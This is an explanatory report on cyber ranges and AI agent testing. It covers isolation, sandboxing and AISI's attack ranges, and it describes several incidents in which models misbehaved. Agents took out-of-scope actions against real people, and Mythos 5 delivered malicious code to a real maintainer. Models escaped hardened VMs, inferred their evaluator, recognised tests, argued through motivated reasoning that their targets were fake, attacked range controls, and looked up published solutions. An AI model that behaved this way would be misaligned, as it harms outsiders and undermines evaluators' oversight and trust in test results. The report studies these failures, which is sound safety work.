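Nobody can calculate TV for a whole network, because a network has too many features to examine. Testers can get a lower limit by asking experts, or training a model, to tell the range from real networks. If the judges are right 75% of the time, TV is at least 0.5. If they do no better than chance, they may still have missed a difference. Lamp and colleagues built a similar model, but its accuracy of more than 90% can't be converted into a TV for simulated users, because it had learned to tell people's computers from printers and servers.

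### How common are tests?

Assuming that a network is equally likely to be real or a test is convenient for measuring a range's realism, but someone who comes across an unfamiliar network usually has good reason to think it is real. Suppose only 1 network in 1,000 is a test, and 90% of tests and 5% of real networks have default machine names. Out of 1,000 networks, about 50 real ones will have default names, and the one test probably will too. A network with default names therefore has only about a 2% chance of being a test.

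The calculation is easier with odds. The sign is 18 times as likely on a test as on a real network (90% ÷ 5%), so each independent sign multiplies the odds by 18:

| Signs seen | Odds of a test | Probability of a test |
|---|---|---|
| None looked for yet | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 18 to 999 | 1.8% |
| Two | 324 to 999 | 24% |
| Three | 5,832 to 999 | 85% |

McHugh used the same reasoning to show why intrusion detectors need extremely low false-alarm rates. In his example, a detector examines a million events, of which 20 are attacks. It catches all 20 but also raises false alarms on 0.1% of the other events, or about 1,000, so only 2% of its alarms are real.

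How much each sign adds depends on whether it is independent of the others. If staff made every machine on a range from the same template, the default names, identical installation dates and empty document folders all come from that template. Anyone who has seen the default names should expect the other two signs, so those two add much less than the table suggests. Range staff may also be able to remove several signs at once by correcting the template.

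Accuracy at telling ranges from real systems is a misleading measure of realism when tests are rare. If one in 1,000 cases is a test, someone who always answers "real" will be right 99.9% of the time, however crude the ranges are. Total variation distance (TV) does not depend on how common tests are, so it is better for comparing two ranges.

### Realistic enough for what?

A range can produce accurate test results even if people can easily tell it from the real system. If every machine on the water company's copy were called "range-01" or "range-02", a judge would identify the copy immediately, but a red team would still find the same route to the pumps as on the real network if the software, passwords and firewall rules were correct. Conversely, the drone's environment might fool experts for days and still give the Navy misleading results if it imitated the radio link badly.

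It therefore makes sense to judge a range's fidelity only against the question the test is meant to answer. The useful comparison is whether the same attack succeeds, or the same detector raises the same alarms, on the range and on the real network. McHugh's pilot study would have checked this.

It is hard to know in advance which details matter. Lincoln Laboratory's team crafted its traffic carefully, down to the wording of the emails, and could hardly have predicted that a packet counter would reveal the attacks. Often there is also no result from a real system to compare with, because companies have more need for a range when a red team can't safely attack their real equipment, such as pumps.

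People also reuse environments for new purposes. Lincoln Laboratory designed the 1998 evaluation for DARPA-funded detectors, but the organisers of a machine-learning contest later used a processed version of the data. Even if an environment was realistic enough for its first purpose, its realism needs to be checked again before it is used for another.

Finally, judging a range's fidelity by the question it is meant to answer assumes that the test subject behaves the same whether or not it recognises the range. A hired red team will usually attack a network it knows is a copy, but a criminal who recognises a decoy network will leave, and an AI model that notices a test may behave better than it otherwise would. With criminals and AI models, details that seem irrelevant to the question, such as the wallpaper on office computers, can change the result by revealing the range.

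## How is a range kept apart from real networks?

Government ranges that run live malware normally have no route to the public internet, so an attack cannot spread beyond the range. People who test AI agents have often left a route open, because a real attacker would have one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this in July 2026, and some of the agents took actions against real people and organisations.

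### Closed networks and security levels

The simplest way to isolate a range is to leave it unconnected to any outside network. If the water company's twelve nodes have no outside connection, a worm released on one can reach only the other eleven. The Test Resource Management Center says the National Cyber Range's security architecture and sanitisation tools let customers use malware without restriction.

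Isolation makes a range inconvenient to run, because staff have to check every update, manual and software licence and bring it in by hand. A program that confirms its licence over the internet won't start. Ward's *National Cyber Ranges* describes a facility where half the space is a SCIF that holds everything a classified event needs, including the licences.

Ranges also have to keep their customers' secrets apart. The National Cyber Range does this on shared equipment, using a design called Multiple Independent Levels of Security in slides published by the National Academies. Staff divide the machines among the events, each event runs at its own level of secrecy, and network controls block traffic between events. Once staff have sanitised a machine, they can use it for an event at a different level. A range could instead buy a set of machines for each level, but with three equal sets, for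 unclassified, secret and top-secret work, two-thirds of the machines would be idle in any week when every customer needed the secret ones.

Sharing equipment saves money but makes mistakes more serious. One wrong setting on a shared switch could connect a top-secret event to an unclassified one. The people who configured the switch can easily miss their own error, which is one reason for *accreditation*. This is a formal decision by an outside authority that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Defense Intelligence Agency accredits the National Cyber Range.

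Accreditation takes time and covers the system the inspectors saw, so a large change can require another round of approval. This is inconvenient for a facility that builds a different network for every customer. The range's exemption for customers' "black boxes" avoids some of the delay, presumably because the inspectors approved the way the range contains any equipment.

### Links between sites

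A closed network can cover a large area. The Joint Information Operations Range, the network run from Norfolk that the 2015 audit examined, connects ranges, training sites and military users around the world. HigherGov's *Joint Information Operations Range* describes it as a "closed-loop" network, meaning that traffic stays among its members. Such networks normally encrypt their data so it can travel over ordinary long-distance cables without anyone on the way reading or altering it.

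The network lets teams practise with real cyber weapons without an adversary watching and without accidentally hitting their own side's systems. It carries hundreds of rehearsals a year, at classification levels from unclassified to top secret. Members can also share what they have built, such as targets, simulated internet traffic and opposing forces.

Each member of the Joint Information Operations Range needs its own connection point. Norket's *NPS Gains Access to Joint Information Operations Range* reports that the Naval Postgraduate School got one so that its staff and students could do classified experiments. Encryption protects the data between sites, but it doesn't stop one member from sending malware to another. Two ranges that join for an exercise therefore depend on each other's isolation, and a careless internet connection at one site could expose both.

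### Cleaning up after malware

Deleting an infected file isn't enough to make a machine safe for the next customer. Malware can leave copies elsewhere on the disk, and some hides in *firmware*, the small built-in programs that start up parts such as disks and network cards. Reinstalling the operating system leaves firmware unchanged.

A briefing on the National Cyber Range from NDIA, a defence industry association, claims that staff can reuse even machines that have run sophisticated malicious code nobody has analysed. This is a strong claim because staff can't search for traces of a program they know nothing about, so they have to reset everything the program could have changed. Outsiders have no good way to check how often this fails.

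Sanitising a range between events takes machine time and destroys evidence. The Test Resource Management Center says sanitisation leaves no trace of the environment or its data, so a customer can't recover a log they forgot to save. Sanitisation is much easier with virtual machines, because staff can delete the used copy and start a new one from a saved image.

### An imitation internet

Most software is written for computers connected to the internet, so a closed range has to imitate it. When a computer opens a website, it first gets the site's numerical address from a *name server*, then sends its request to that address. A range runs its own name servers. If a clerk at the water company looks up a supplier, the name server returns the address of the eleventh node, which holds copies of a few of the supplier's pages. The clerk's browser needs no changes, but staff have to issue security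 certificates for the copied sites and set the office computers to trust those certificates, or the browser will show a warning.

The Pentagon range that copies the department's own network also models that network's connection to the internet. Slides from AFCEA (2013) show a global backbone, firewalls and an internet access point, to which the armed services attach models of their own bases. Defenders can then practise on a model of the boundary they normally guard.

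An imitation internet can change how malware behaves. The WannaCry worm of 2017 tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. On a range whose imitation internet answered every request, WannaCry would have seemed harmless.

A human red team can manage with a small imitation internet because its members prepare their tools beforehand. An AI agent usually has only what the testers put in its sandbox. Suppose an agent on the water company's network reaches the operator's workstation and needs a software package to communicate with the pump controller. On the real internet, it could download one along with any other packages it depends on. It might also look up the controller's manual or search for an error message that its training data did not cover. If a closed range lacks any of these resources, the agent may fail for a reason that has little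 to do with its skill.

### How AI evaluators isolate a run

AISI released a free set of tools for this in August 2025, which it describes in AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. It works with Inspect, the institute's software for running AI tests. Inspect keeps the model apart from the place where its commands run:

1. The model asks to run a command.
2. Inspect, which runs outside the sandbox, receives the request and passes the command in.
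3. The command runs inside the sandbox, where it can change files or contact other machines in the environment.
4. Inspect collects the output and returns it to the model.

The model can therefore stay in its developer's data centre while the sandbox has no internet connection. This removes one obstacle to testing commercial models on a closed range, though only for unclassified work, because the developer's computers receive the output of every command. The arrangement also leaves a channel open between the sandbox and Inspect, and AISI is considering how to respond if an agent tries to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

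The institute divides isolation into three parts, which testers can set separately. *Tooling* isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can run code. *Host* isolation stops the model from breaking out into the computer that runs the sandbox. *Network* isolation controls which other systems it can contact. An agent that only answers questions about a document may not need to run code, while one that attacks the water company needs many tools, strong host isolation and access to twelve nodes.

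For host isolation, the toolkit offers containers or virtual machines. A *container* is a sealed-off group of programs that shares the core of its operating system with other containers on the same computer. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that takes over that system still has another barrier to cross. AISI recommends virtual machines for high-risk tests, although they start more slowly and use more memory than containers. If each one needed an extra gigabyte, 1,000 simultaneous runs of the water company's network, with 12 virtual machines per run, would need an extra 12 terabytes.

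The choice of isolation method needs regular review as models improve. AISI has published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of containers. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own test environments, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

Information can also leak into a sandbox. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of its research. The agent learned this without escaping, even though the institute had already taken some precautions. Testers who don't want an agent to recognise a test therefore have to remove names, dates and old records from the sandbox as well as block the way out.

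### The incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test comparing a new cyber range with an older one. The institute ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent worked in a virtual machine with open internet access. AISI had also switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

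In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet outside the test's scope. AISI counted 19 such actions, directed at real people and organisations, and found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are a poor guide to how often the models would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, since material that one agent left on the internet reached agents in later runs. AISI could wipe its virtual machines, but it needed an outside company's help to remove the material that remained on the internet.

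The incident was mainly a failure of test administration. Host isolation worked, since no agent broke out of its virtual machine or attacked the institute's own systems. AISI had chosen to open the network, having judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and did not revisit that decision quickly enough. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the institute also hadn't told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules.

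Monitoring was weak too. The out-of-scope activity began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until the 28th, when the institute's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. Monitoring the test itself might have avoided most of the three-day delay.

Better administration would not have removed every cause, because some agents went out of scope even with correct instructions and a task they could solve. AISI later replayed the scenario to study why. But a range has to contain an agent regardless of why it goes out of scope, just as it has to contain malware. AISI (2026) likewise says test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. The institute also admits that in several cases only the caution of people outside the test prevented a worse outcome.

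AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). First, it tightened control of internet access, which staff now have to justify for each test. Second, it introduced monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. Third, it changed how it designs tests and planned extra checks that an agent can solve each task by the intended route. AISI's other tests already had finer network controls, so the first change mostly brought its cyber ranges up to the same standard.

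iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for earlier cases it might have missed. The institute said it would ask METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident. OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer in which agents exceeded their limits during cybersecurity tests, though the law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that the causes differed and call for different remedies.

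### Between open and closed

Testers can give an agent some of what the internet offers without connecting it to everything:

| Type of access | What the agent gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | The live internet | It can affect outsiders, and the internet changes between runs |
| **Filtered** | Approved sites, through a gateway that checks each request | A site that looks safe may let visitors post or upload |
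| **Local copy** | Packages and manuals that staff copied earlier | Copies take up space and go out of date |
| **Recorded** | Saved responses from real sites | There is no answer to a request that nobody recorded |
| **Simulated** | Responses that another AI model invents | The responses may be wrong or contradict each other |
| **Closed** | Only what is in the sandbox | It may fail because a tool is missing |

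Recordings suit tasks in which agents nearly always request the same pages. Suppose a recording covers 95% of the requests that agents make, and an agent makes 40 requests in a run. If the requests are independent, the chance that the recording covers all of them is only 13%:

0.95^40 ≈ 0.13

With 99.5% coverage, the chance rises to 82%. Testers could reach that coverage by adding the pages that agents requested in trial runs but couldn't find. Copying a whole package library locally avoids much of this work, because the copy includes packages that nobody expected an agent to request.

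Filters need to limit what agents can do on an approved site, as well as which sites they can reach. A gateway that lets agents download from a code-sharing site should normally stop them from creating accounts or posting. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance published by the Australian government in November 2026, warns against depending only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards to control an agent. It also recommends short-lived passwords that staff can quickly revoke, and practice runs of the emergency shutdown.

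Simulation is most useful for testing whether an agent would harm outsiders, because testers can't ethically expose real outsiders to that risk. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used a tool in which language models simulate the entire scenario, so no action had any effect outside the test. Simulation is a poor way to measure technical skill, though, because a model that invents a command's output may let an attack succeed when it would have failed on a real machine.

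A closed test can make a dangerous model look safe. If an agent fails to reach the pumps only because it couldn't download a package, the water company will wrongly conclude that the model is safe. This is the best argument for an open connection, but a local copy of the package library would fix the problem without exposing anyone. An open connection adds realism mainly when the task depends on current information or on other people, and it puts at risk people who never agreed to take part.

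That risk is harder to accept when a testbed does many runs. A large public testbed might do 1,000 in a day. If each run independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an action against an outsider, the chance of at least one such action in those 1,000 runs would be 63%.

Opinion has moved towards closed environments since the summer of 2026. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security experts who think the models with the strongest cyber skills may need completely closed environments. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided in October to cut off its most advanced models from the internet during training.

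A public testbed could start every run closed, with a local library of packages and manuals, and add filtered access when a task needs it. Testers could measure how much the restrictions lower scores by giving agents harmless tasks, such as repairing a program, with and without the filter. If the scores are about the same, testers have little reason to open the connection for an attack on the water company.

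## What have cyber ranges built for AI agents shown?

In March 2026, no AI agent had completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a company network. By December, two models had broken into a much better protected network in every run they finished. These results are strong evidence of what agents can do when someone tells them to attack, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave when nobody is testing them, partly because some models now detect tests.

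### From puzzles to ranges

AISI began testing models' hacking skills in 2023 by asking them questions, then moved to *capture-the-flag* puzzles. A model solves one by finding a weakness in a small system and retrieving a hidden piece of text, the flag. The puzzles are cheap to run and easy to grade, but each tests a single skill. An intruder at the water company would have to combine many skills over hours or days, remember what worked on earlier machines and decide where to go next.

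The puzzles were also getting too easy. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete AISI's expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) cites a rise from 6% to over 75% within twenty months on similar puzzles. Such tests are approaching *saturation*, where the best models score too high for the test to distinguish between them.

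### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first two published ranges each contain a chain of planted weaknesses. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* quotes AISI thanking SpecterOps, an American security company, for designing and building the ranges.

The larger range, "The Last Ones", copies a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. The other range, "Cooling Tower", has seven steps and ends with an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that operates the water company's pumps.

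An agent's score is the number of steps it completes. The Decoder notes that AISI also marks nine milestones along the 32 steps. Partial credit lets evaluators compare weak models that never finish. But because the steps form a chain, an agent that gets stuck on one step can't show what it could do on later ones. Mythos Preview failed at Cooling Tower in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the attempt did little to test its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that an agent that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may just be bad at following a long plan.

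The steps also differ in how long they take. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's March 2026 study of both ranges, estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete The Last Ones, including about 6 hours for the first 22 steps. The last ten steps would therefore take about 48 minutes each on average, compared with 16 minutes for the earlier ones. An agent that completes 22 steps has done 69% of the steps, but those steps account for only 43% of the estimated human time. AISI put the total at 20 hours in its April and July posts without explaining the change, so the human estimate is best treated as a rough guide.

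### The March study

The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a limit of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best run by any model, at any token limit, reached step 22. Cooling Tower was harder. The newest models averaged between 1.2 and 1.4 of its seven steps, and no run got past three.

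Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. In the study, performance rose log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. An attacker with a larger budget can benefit from this without any special skill.

A log-linear trend becomes expensive quickly. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, about 6.2 more than with 10 million. If the trend had continued, an average run would have needed this many further tenfold increases to finish:

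(32 − 16) ÷ 6.2 ≈ 2.6

That is about 380 times as many tokens. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, so the longer run would have cost about $32,000. But a newer model finished the range within the old limit first.

### How soon the first ranges fell

In April 2026, about a month after the study, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in three of ten runs. It averaged 22 steps, as many as the best run in the study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range, finishing two of ten runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had also completed Cooling Tower, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

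| Models tested | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| **Seven models, up to February 2026** | Never completed; best run 22 of 32 steps | Never completed; best run 3 of 7 steps |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, April** | 3 of 10 runs | Never completed |
| **GPT-5.5, first report** | 2 of 10 runs | Never completed |
| **Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May** | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |

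Ten runs are enough to show that a model can finish a range, but too few to rank models of similar ability. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as three successes versus six would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. Help Net Security reports three successes for GPT-5.5 instead of two, a difference that chance could also easily explain.

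The Last Ones remained useful for testing weaker models. In July, AISI used it to test *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, including by removing their safeguards. GLM-5.2, the best of them, got about as far as an Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. A full run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. That month, the joint British and American *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed well below the leading models on the same network.

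### A range with no planted way in

AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The builders, again including SpecterOps, planted no weaknesses. They encrypted or signed internal traffic, installed software that watches each machine for attacks, and gave administrators a separate computer for sensitive work.

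AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | None | — | — |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, who had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer". The agents formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen agents do this on its earlier ranges.

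GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but its true success rate could be below 100%. A model with a 78% success rate would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). Even 78% would be a very high rate for a range without a planted route.

The way AISI set up the network gives better reasons for caution, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several. A mistake in a router's settings let the models pass as a machine inside the network and skip the outer machines they should have had to break into first. AISI had switched off one of Windows' password protections because it worked badly inside virtual machines. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. Some of these differences made the attack easier, but the lack of old equipment and careless users may have made it harder, because both often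 give intruders a way in. Real companies also make mistakes with routers, but repeating the runs with the setting corrected would show how much this one helped the models.

### Why one range can exaggerate progress

Judging by Zero Energy alone, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol looks absolute. On other tests it is large but more gradual. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on the company's own tests. Its set of attack scenarios, CyScenarioBench, showed a rise from 27% to 59%. Another set, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws:

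| FrontierCyber challenges | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | 14% | 63% |
| **Medium** | 15% | 30% |
| **Hard** | 17% | 39% |
| **Elite** | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide. But testing many targets can still show improvement between never succeeding and always succeeding.

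When an attack requires a long chain of steps, completion rates are likely to jump suddenly as agents improve. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a failure at any of them ends the run. An agent that succeeds at each step 95% of the time will finish about 19% of its runs (0.95^32). At 99% per step, it will finish about 72%. A small gain in reliability can therefore look like a new ability. Agents can often retry a failed step, which reduces this effect, but a single range is still a poor guide to how fast models are improving.

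Outside researchers can also build their own ranges. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) presents an open set of ranges in which agents break into websites and then move through company-like networks. A program checks the evidence for each success. Agents also found vulnerabilities that were not part of the benchmark.

### What happens when somebody defends the network

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower have no defenders, and agents are not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy has automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigates what it detects. On an undefended copy of the water company's network, an agent could guess thousands of passwords without being locked out. AISI therefore concluded in April only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them.

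Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested how adding a defender would affect an attack by setting an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 against defending agents using either the same model or a smaller one. The defenders had administrators' passwords and, in the two professional exercises, also a map of the network, access to its monitoring tools and a 30-minute head start. The table shows the results with Opus 4.6 on both sides.

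| Network | No defender | AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| **6 machines, one hour** | 6 of 6 flags | 4 flags with one machine defended; none with all defended |
| **30 machines, one hour** | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 flags with one machine defended; none with all defended |
| **Company exercise** | 11 of 13 machines in about 4 hours | 6 of 13 machines in about 12 hours |
| **Military exercise** | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | No machines in about 7 hours |

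The paper's summary reports that attackers succeeded 0–55% of the time against defenders, but this seems to exclude the runs in which a defender guarded only one machine. The successful defenders on the 30-machine network blocked so much traffic that nobody could reach the servers, which helps explain the zeros. The researchers counted captured flags but didn't measure whether the network still worked. The water company couldn't protect itself this way for long, because its staff need their mail and its operators need to reach the pumps.

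The comparison for the military exercise is uneven too. Without a defender, the attacker had about 48 hours, and it captured only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. With a defender, it had one session of about seven hours and captured nothing. When the researchers used the smaller model as the defender, the attacker again captured nothing in more than four and a half hours. But that defender had put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the ones under attack, and the attacker failed mainly because of strong passwords and other existing protections. Those protections were presumably there during the undefended sessions too, so lack of time probably explains part of the result.

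The company exercise is more informative because the attacker still won. The defender changed the passwords on the network but left the factory password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the new ones, so the attacker read them there. The attack took about three times as long as before, which on a real network would give people more time to notice. But the researchers ran each combination of defender and exercise only once, and some of the researchers work for companies that sell ranges or security AI.

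Defenders also reveal how noisy an attack is. In the military exercise, the monitoring system raised 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes of the attacker's first scans. Without a defender, those scans would have had no consequences for the attacker. Scores on undefended ranges are therefore very likely too high as predictions for well-defended networks. It is hard to know by how much, because an agent that has no reason to be quiet may be capable of more stealth than it shows.

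Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that AI defenders would also keep a range difficult, because they would improve along with attackers. That would help defenders practise, but it would make scores harder to compare. An attacker that wins half its runs in both 2026 and 2027 might have improved a great deal if the defender had also become much better. To track attackers' progress, testers would need to keep the same defender for years or report results against several.

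The attacking agents sometimes went outside the task. When defenders blocked them, some attacked the range's own control systems. In one test without a defender, an agent collected 19 of 27 flags, but the researchers could verify only 14 because it had looked up published solutions. Both are problems with the agents' conduct more than their skill, and counting flags would not reveal them.

### Models that suspect a test

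*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's belief, correct or not, that someone is testing it. This belief can distort a test of the model's conduct. The model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are fake and nobody can get hurt, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. It may also look safer than it is, by holding back when it thinks evaluators are checking its behaviour.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked for both kinds of suspicion in eight recent models. They used the fully simulated test that AISI had given GPT-6 Astra in September, before the model's release. Each of its 100 hacking challenges starts with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers measured how often agents gave up on the permitted target and tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, such as a volunteer who maintains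 free software. They ran each challenge two to five times per model and had an AI model search the agents' written reasoning for signs of suspicion.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tools' results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| **Mythos 5** | 60% | Under 10% |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 32% | 89% |
| **Opus 4.8** | 8% | Under 10% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 7% | 24% |
| **Opus 5** | 1% | Under 10% |
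| **Mythos 5.1** | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| **GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5** | 0% | Under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret. The model was usually right that its results were fake, and it might have been more careful with a real person's project. But its instructions still put these targets off limits.

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but their low rates are hard to interpret because they also raised the possibility of a test of their conduct much more often. Mythos 5 raised it in only 2% of runs, although it identified such a test 45% of the time when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise. Either better training or better recognition of tests could explain the newer models' lower rates. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation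 is right.

A good result can be much weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Opus 5.5 made no such attempt in 300 runs. If those runs were independent and the model suspected nothing, its true rate would very likely be below 1%. But if it recognised the test in 90% of them, only 30 runs would show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and no attempts in 30 runs would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. Testers also can't be sure which runs to discard, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

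### Telling the model that the target is real

In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer while describing the people it was targeting as "personas". In work published in October, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the scenario in a simulation to test whether the model had honestly misunderstood the situation. If it had, better information should have stopped it.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full record with a shorter summary to avoid running out of memory. The researchers took such a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "sim", then added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. They tested nine levels, from no added statements to 16, and ran the scenario 25 times at each level for up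 to 50 turns. In separate runs, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer.

With about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the test. But it still carried on with the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. When the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. A clear prohibition worked much better than information about harm, though 3 in 25 is still a high failure rate for a direct order.

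The model's explanations were often poor. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often answered that he must be part of the exercise because his project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Some answers were circular, claiming that the target couldn't be a stranger because a responsible designer would never let an agent attack one. A few treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They called this "motivated reasoning" and suspected that training had rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish a task.

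Other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, also continued the attack after answering that it would cause real harm. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Models may also be less willing to start an attack than to continue one, since GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 simulated challenges but often carried on in the replay, where the attack was already under way.

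The maintainer in the replay was simulated, so Mythos 5 was right to doubt the statements in its summary. That is one objection to the replay, but the model had also attacked in July, when the maintainer was a real person. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published alongside AISI's findings, likewise treats the July incident as evidence about the model's behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even if a model states that its surroundings are fake. They cite OpenAI's finding that in 0.76% of ordinary internal use, its models reasoned that they were in a simulation. At that rate, a million real tasks would include about 7,600 in which a model might believe its actions had no consequences.

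### Ability, conduct and realism

A range measures ability well because success is hard to fake if testers check how the agent achieved it. An agent that takes over Zero Energy without help must have the skills to do so. Failure is less informative because a better scaffold or a larger budget might have changed the result.

It is much harder to learn from a range whether an agent would attack anyone on its own initiative. On The Last Ones, an agent attacks because its instructions tell it to. A range can test the agent's conduct only by giving it a chance to exceed those instructions, and then its beliefs about the situation matter. An attack on an outsider would be worrying, but an agent that doesn't attack one may be well behaved or may have recognised the test.

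Some researchers think more realistic tests can narrow this gap. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test set-up whose records the tested models could not reliably tell from records of real use. The judge's task measures a range's resemblance to a real network in a similar way. A model that can't tell the difference has less opportunity to behave well only for the test. AISI is also working on more realistic simulations, partly because GPT-6 Astra's outputs so often expressed doubt about the existing ones that the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replay.

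But newer models may detect a fake set-up that older ones did not. The share of runs containing a statement that tool results were fake rose from under 10% with GPT-5.5 to 24% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 89% with GPT-6 Astra. Hacking tests are especially hard to disguise because even genuine hacking competitions use artificial networks, so an agent often has good reason to doubt that its target is real. Testers may do better to study agents on ordinary work, such as repairing a company's software, where realistic records are easier to make and an unauthorised attack would reveal just as much.

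## What does it take to keep a range useful?

A cyber range can lose its value when its computers wear out, when its environments stop resembling the networks they copy, or when AI models become good enough to solve its tests or learn the answers in training. Replacing computers mostly takes money and planning. The other problems call for a steady supply of new environments, and a testbed for AI agents may need new ones every few months.

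### Replacing the computers

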